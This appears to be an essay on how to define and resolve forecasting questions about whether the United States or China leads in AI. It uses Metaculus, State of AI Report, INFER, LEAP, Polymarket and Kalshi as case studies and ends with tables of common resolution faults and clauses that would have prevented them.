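People who disagree can write the definition together. Nosek and colleagues see an advantage in having two researchers with competing theories agree on one design, because the result can then support one theory over the other. For a question about AI, one author could expect China to lead and the other the United States, and each could veto a measure. The 1980 bet came close to this, since Ehrlich chose the metals and so couldn't complain that Simon had picked favourable ones.

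The agreement did not make the bet a good test of scarcity, since recessions and cartels also move metal prices. Econlib describes a later analysis in which the researcher Hannah Ritchie found that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, although prices swung widely within decades. Negotiations can also fail, as they did when Ehrlich and Simon tried to agree on terms for a rematch.

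Another remedy is to ask several parallel questions with different measures, although a second measure that always agrees with the first adds no information. In the earlier example, one Yes meant a 64% chance of a true lead. If a second measure is equally accurate and its errors are independent, two Yeses raise that chance to 92%, while one Yes and one No lower it to 37%.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, offer a way to check for such duplicates. They split the variation in models' scores into independent directions, and let λᵢ be the share of the variation along direction *i*. The effective number of measures is then

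ED = 1/Σλᵢ²

The effective number of independent benchmarks is 6 when six benchmarks vary independently and equally, and 1 when all six rank every model alike. It was 1.7 for the six benchmarks on Hugging Face's retired leaderboard, so a set of questions based on them would have seemed to provide much more evidence than it did.

Parallel questions take more of forecasters' time, and they let people quote only the result they like. Nosek and colleagues make the same point about a laboratory that preregisters 20 experiments and gets one positive result, which may well be luck. Whoever writes the questions should list them all in advance and publish every outcome together.

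An expert panel can judge who leads without relying on any one measure. Q16 PBC (2026), a public benefit corporation, set up a volunteer panel to assess global AI capability every quarter, with the first full cycle planned for October 2026. It asks that panelists not work for any developer they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but not national loyalties or strong opinions about AI, and it excludes some of the people who know the models best. A forecasting question that depends on a panel should specify in advance the members, the exact wording they will vote on and the voting rule.

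Experts could also help at the start by choosing the definition from data with the country names scrambled. Nosek and colleagues suggest scrambling data so that analysts can settle technical problems without learning the outcome. Scrambling would work imperfectly here, because an expert may recognise a model from its scores.

Finally, the writer can set rules in advance for revising the definition. For example, each January the next test on a published reserve list could replace any benchmark on which the best models from both countries score above 95%. The change could apply only to snapshots at least six months away, so that nobody could use it to make a failing forecast come true. This keeps the measure more current than pinning one version would, but whoever writes the reserve list can slant that too, and a list from 2026 may omit the abilities that matter in 2029.

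### A rigid definition or a judged one

The case for a rigid definition is that everyone can check it and nobody can lobby the person who applies it. Its faults are visible from the start, so forecasters can allow for them. If a panel judges who leads instead, it can keep up with changes in what people mean by "leading", and it can disregard a technicality or a model obviously trained for the test.

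The value of using a panel's judgement depends on how predictable the panel is. Suppose a panel recognises 85% of true leads and wrongly gives a Yes in only 5% of cases where there is no true lead. With the same 20% starting chance, a Yes from the panel means an 81% chance of a true lead, compared with 64% for the rigid measure. Now suppose there is an even chance that the panel is lenient and wrongly gives a Yes in 25% of cases where there is no true lead. If readers can't tell which kind of panel they have, a Yes means only a 59% chance of a true lead, so the rigid measure is better.

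For questions that last about a year, a rigid definition is usually better, because what people mean by capability has little time to change and a panel with no record is hard to predict. Over five years or more, an old test will probably drift further from what people care about than a panel's judgement would. A question writer with enough forecasters can ask both versions. If forecasters give China 30% on the rigid question and 15% on the one judged by a panel, readers can see before either resolves that forecasters expect the rigid definition to be more favourable to China.

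## What forecasting projects wrote and how their questions resolve

Several forecasting projects have asked who leads in AI, or by how much. Most chose a measure and a date in advance but were less careful to specify which version of the measure would count and who would decide hard cases.

### Metaculus: the American lead in months

Forecasters answer Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) with a number rather than a Yes or No, estimating the American lead "in the following AI benchmarks on January 1, 2027". The question opened on 11 June 2025, closes on 28 February 2027 and is due to resolve on 1 June 2027. By October 2025 it had 101 forecasters.

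| Benchmark | Subject | Median forecast, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 2.39 months |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics problems | 2.93 months |
| "Top Capabilities Benchmark" | Depends on which benchmark it is | 3.05 months |

In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress and an arms race between the United States and China. The announcement thanked the AI Futures team for its input. The forecasters' median estimates of the American lead over the rest of the world are less than half the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has measured between the United States and China since 2023. The lead over the rest of the world can be shorter than the lead over China alone, but never longer, because the rest of the world includes China.

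It makes sense to leave the third benchmark unnamed, because the test that best separates models in January 2027 may not have existed in June 2025, and a named test could have saturated by then. But whoever picks the top benchmark, by a rule or by judgement, may also decide the answer. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The median forecast of 3.05 months lies between the two, so a forecaster who knew exactly how good every model would be could still be wrong by about two months in either direction, depending on which index is used.

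A question that names FrontierMath also needs to specify a version, because Epoch AI has corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The forecast of the American lead on FrontierMath looks low given the evidence from 2026. Kimi K3 came out in July and scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was available by the end of 2025. Unless another foreign model did better, the American lead was then at least six and a half months.

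A model's nationality matters more when a question compares the United States with the rest of the world than when it compares the United States with China. Epoch AI has at times listed Google DeepMind's models as partly British. This makes little difference in a comparison with China, because other American models are close behind. But if a Gemini model counts as British in a comparison with the rest of the world, the American lead could fall to zero or become negative.

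Forecasting continues for eight weeks after 1 January 2027, when some relevant scores will already be public, so late forecasters will have an easier task. The five months before resolution give testers time to score models released at the end of 2026.

### The State of AI Report and "a major leaderboard"

The State of AI Report is an annual survey with predictions for the following year, which its publisher later grades. The publisher is Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, according to a summary by a Korean developer community (PyTorchKR, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*, 2026). In *The State of AI Report 2026*, its author, Benaich (2026), writes that since 2013 he has invested in companies that build and apply AI.

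In October 2025 the report predicted that "a Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", with "LMArena/Artificial Analysis" as examples. (LMArena is an earlier name for Arena.) The prediction had no probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score.

A year later, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this prediction a "Hit" because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July. It also noted that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy". Other readings of the prediction lead to a different grade.

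| What counts as a major leaderboard | Kimi K3's position, July 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Any well-known ranking, including one for a single task | First in web development | Hit |
| Arena's overall text ranking | Tenth or eleventh | Miss |
| The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third | Miss |

MUFG's table for 23 July lists Kimi K3 tenth in Arena's overall ranking. *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI rankings* lists it eleventh, with 1,485 points compared with 1,508 for Fable 5.

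"Major" could mean that the website is well known or that the ranking is broad. "E.g." makes the list of leaderboards open-ended, and both named websites publish several rankings. But "overtakes the frontier" suggests something broader than being the best at building web pages.

State of AI had already written, in a mid-2026 page on the same prediction, that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". By that test, the web development ranking was not enough. The best Chinese model led neither broad ranking, and Benaich reported in October 2026 that Anthropic led the Intelligence Index and Google led Arena.

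"Partial" would have been easier to defend than "Hit" for Kimi K3's narrow lead. The State of AI Report gave a Partial in a similar case, its prediction that a film made with AI would win major audience praise and cause a backlash. An AI short film won a public vote and caused a backlash, but broad acclaim "remained unestablished".

The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so a stricter grade here would have halved the number of hits. It would have lowered the hit rate across all 69 predictions graded since 2018 only slightly, from 48% to 46%.

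In its launch text for the 2025 report, Air Street Press (2025) gave a shorter and even looser version of the prediction: "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." GLM-5.2's first place in an agentic coding ranking, which The Next Web reported in July 2026, would probably have satisfied it.

The report's 2018 prediction that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough" had the same weakness. The report counted it as a Hit after Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes, but someone with a higher standard for "significant" could have called it a Miss. None of the nine predictions in the 2026 report is about which country leads. One is just "AGI 2027", which leaves the grader to decide what artificial general intelligence is and what has to happen in 2027.

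### Splitting "who is winning" into parts

INFER, a crowd-forecasting programme that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, divides a broad question into narrower ones, a method it calls strategic question decomposition. It first identifies the factors that contribute to the answer. It then finds signals of each factor that people can forecast, and writes a question about each signal.

INFER's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) applies the method to the United States, China "or someone else". Using the OECD's metrics, INFER chose three factors, which were research (academic advances), human capital (the people who work in AI) and technology (innovation and development). INFER planned to compare the United States with China, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom and others where a comparison made sense.

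For an earlier question on whether the United States would keep its competitive advantage in AI, INFER used six factors from a 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The factors were strategy, talent, innovation, protection of intellectual property and technology, microelectronics, and associated technologies such as quantum computing and robotics.

The two lists emphasise different strengths. The longer list has a separate factor for microelectronics, under which INFER asked whether the United States could regain and keep a two-generation lead. On the shorter list, chips fall under technology, if they are included at all, and research makes up a third of the factors. In 2022, INFER described China as a world leader in AI publications and patents, so a reader who counted factors would tend to see China as stronger on the shorter list.

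Each of the smaller questions can pass the clairvoyance test, which improves on asking who is winning. But neither announcement includes a rule for combining the answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that forecasters give China a 70% chance of leading in research, 50% in human capital and 20% in technology, and that the three outcomes are independent.

| What China must do to lead overall | Probability |
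|---|---|
| Lead in all three factors | 7% |
| Lead in at least two | 45% |
| Lead in at least one | 88% |

A project that publishes only the separate forecasts leaves this choice to its readers. That is fine for an official who cares only about talent. Someone who wants one answer needs the rule set before the forecasts come in, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose a rule that gives the answer they want.

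### LEAP: asking a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The report includes each survey question and its results, so readers can check a forecast against the question's exact wording.

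The eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered topics including AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. These topics concern AI in general, not one country's lead over another. But forecasters could easily adapt the METR question to compare countries by asking about the best American and the best Chinese model separately.

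The eighth wave was also the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society, which the panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Keeping the wording fixed serves the same purpose as freezing a capability measure. A change in the answers can't come from a change in the question, though it can still come from a change in who answers.

Some LEAP questions resolve on the panel's own views, so respondents predict what other experts will think. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal explained an error in how the institute had presented the result of one such question, and the institute revised both the report and the post.

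Someone could easily make the same mistake with a question about national leadership. Suppose every expert is certain that 30% of next year's panel will say that China leads. Their median answer is 30%, but reporting that experts give China a 30% chance of leading would be wrong. If the question resolved on a majority vote of that panel, every expert would put China's chance close to zero.

### Prediction markets on Arena's top model

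On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents suggests a probability of about 62%. Polymarket, one of the largest, regularly lists contracts on which company or model will be first on Arena, and its rules have changed repeatedly.

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* resolved according to Arena's scores at noon New York time on 31 August 2025, with the style adjustment off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* used the scores with the adjustment on. The September title stated the setting in brackets, but the words "best" and "top" do not distinguish the two settings.

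In August 2025, traders could easily confuse Arena's adjusted and unadjusted rankings. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had taken first place on Arena in every category. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default view that year, but a trader who bought OpenAI's August contract on this news was betting on the unadjusted ranking, which could have a different leader.

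In spring 2026 Polymarket changed which Arena column decides its best-model contracts. The contracts in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* resolved by score, while those in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* resolved by rank and used score only to break ties. The change should rarely affect the winner. If Arena lowers a model's rank only when another model is significantly better, the model with the highest score always has rank one, and it also wins any tie for that rank.

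In the company contracts from 2025, a tie in score went to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Alibaba would have won a tie with any large American developer and Z.ai would have lost one. Later rules compare unrounded scores first and use alphabetical order only if those are also tied.

By late summer the rules had become much longer. The rules for Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* give the exact web address of the ranking, require the style adjustment to be off, and exclude models that Arena marks "AutoEval", regardless of rank or score. Nobody can add a model after trading opens. The market resolves to "Other" if an unlisted model wins or the leaderboard permanently disappears.

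"Other" cost 26 cents and covered a win by any unlisted model from any country, plus the small chance that Arena would disappear. The three listed models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the prices implied a chance of roughly 73% or more that an American model would win. A Chinese win was not priced separately.

Polymarket's fallback rules also vary. If Arena became unavailable, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would use "another resolution source", while the contracts in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve No. The open-ended fallback is riskier. If Arena had vanished in early October 2026, Google would have won based on Arena's last ranking, but Anthropic would have won based on Artificial Analysis.

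A rule can also contain a placeholder. The text in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31?* refers to "Company B", which Polymarket could replace with another company's name. Traders needed the title to know which company they were betting on. The market had a volume of $447,000.

### A coding contract and a model with two nationalities

Kalshi, another large prediction market, listed contracts on the coding section of LiveBench. The winner is the company with the highest coding average at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Later revisions to the ranking don't count. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't succeed by memorising the answers.

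In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94. Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, but a panel of eight experts gave the company a median probability of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. If the experts were right, a trader who bought Anthropic at 60 cents would lose about 25 cents on average. Seven of the eight named a possible new coding model from OpenAI as the most likely cause of a change. Traders seem to have given more weight to the current ranking than the experts did.

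Kalshi listed nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. The experts gave that a 9.5% chance. One unlisted company, the American firm Abacus.AI, was already fifth with 82.47 points. Its model, Smaug-Agentic, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and scored a point higher than Kimi K3, which was ninth. Kalshi pays out by company, so it doesn't need to decide which country to credit. A question about countries would need a rule for this, because an American company sells Smaug-Agentic but its base model is Chinese.

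Quarterly snapshots that require public availability can also miss a model that is temporarily withdrawn. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Such a snapshot on 30 June would have missed Fable 5, then the leading model, by one day.

### What the prices implied about China

In May 2026, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had prices for seven Chinese companies. ByteDance was at 15%, Z.ai at 11%, DeepSeek at 10%, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Baidu at 9% each, and Meituan at 7%. Each contract pays out if its company ranks first on Arena at any time before the deadline, so more than one can pay out.

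These prices don't determine a single forecast for China. The chance that at least one Chinese company would succeed would be 52% if the seven outcomes were independent, 15% if the others could succeed only when ByteDance did, and 70% if no two could succeed together. A contract on at least one Chinese company succeeding would have avoided this ambiguity.

Thin trading makes the prices even less informative. The whole market had a volume of about $14,000, and nobody had traded Alibaba's contract. Amazon was also at 9%, despite having no model near the top of Arena's table, so prices of this size probably reflect the lack of trading more than the companies' chances.

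商傳媒 reported that traders in an October market gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. That leaves roughly 3% for every other company, including all the Chinese ones. These odds cover a single day less than three weeks away, so they can't show whether traders had also become more sceptical about a Chinese lead over a longer period.

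### One event, two results

The best-documented recent dispute on these markets was over whether the rapper Cardi B performed in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced and mouthed lyrics among other celebrities, but *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that she had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Kalshi's market on who would perform had a volume of more than $47 million, and a similar one on Polymarket had more than $10 million.

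Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi decided it was unclear whether she had performed, and it settled its market at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its market as Yes, a decision that was then disputed. Under those resolutions, a trader who had paid 50 cents for Yes on each platform would have lost 24 cents on Kalshi and gained 50 cents on Polymarket.

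Both platforms had the same video of the event but no definition of "perform", so more evidence would not have helped. The Arena markets avoid this problem by tying "best" to one row of a table, and their remaining problems come from the choice of table. A question on whether China "leads" would have the same weakness as the halftime contracts and leave much more room for disagreement.

Settling at the last price, unlike annulment on Metaculus, pays people according to what other traders believed. A large trade just before the pause could therefore change everyone's payment.

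### The projects compared

| Project | What it fixed | What the wording leaves open | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Date and two benchmarks | Identity of the third benchmark | Lead of 2.4 to 3.1 months (October 2025) | Open until 28 February 2027 |
| State of AI Report | One-year deadline | Meaning of "major" | Yes, with no probability | Graded a Hit |
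| INFER | Three factors | How to combine them | Separate for each question | No rule for an overall result |
| LEAP | Wording of repeated questions | Who will be on later panels | On AI in general | Surveys continue |
| Polymarket, first on Arena in 2026 | Ranking and deadline | Chance for China as a whole | ByteDance 15% (May) | Open until 31 December |
| Kalshi, LiveBench coding | Score, hour and treatment of revisions | Country of a retrained model | Anthropic almost 60% (August) | Open until 31 December |

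Most of the faults recur across projects, and a sentence or two in the criteria would have prevented each of them.

| Fault | Where it occurs | Clause that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended measure | Metaculus' third benchmark; "e.g." in the State of AI prediction | "Only the overall Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index counts." |
| Undefined word | "Major"; "perform" | "A ranking for a single task, such as web development, does not count." |
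| Similar titles for different measures | Polymarket's "best" and "top" markets | "The title states whether the style adjustment is on." |
| Vague fallback | "Another resolution source" | "If Arena is unavailable, its latest archived ranking counts. If there is none, all stakes are returned." |
| Incomplete list of outcomes | Kalshi's nine companies | "'Any other company' is a separate contract." |
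| Unclear nationality | Smaug-Agentic; Google DeepMind | "A retrained model belongs to the country of the base model's developer, and a subsidiary to that of its parent company." |
| Model withdrawn on the snapshot date | Claude Fable 5 on 30 June | "A model counts if the public could use it on any day of the quarter." |
| No rule for the whole | INFER's factors; Polymarket's separate companies | "China leads overall if it leads in at least two of the three factors." |
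| Predicted opinion presented as a probability | LEAP's corrected question | "The result is the expected share of the panel, not the chance of the event." |
| Forecaster grades their own prediction | State of AI Report | "Someone outside the firm grades the prediction, using the test published with it." |
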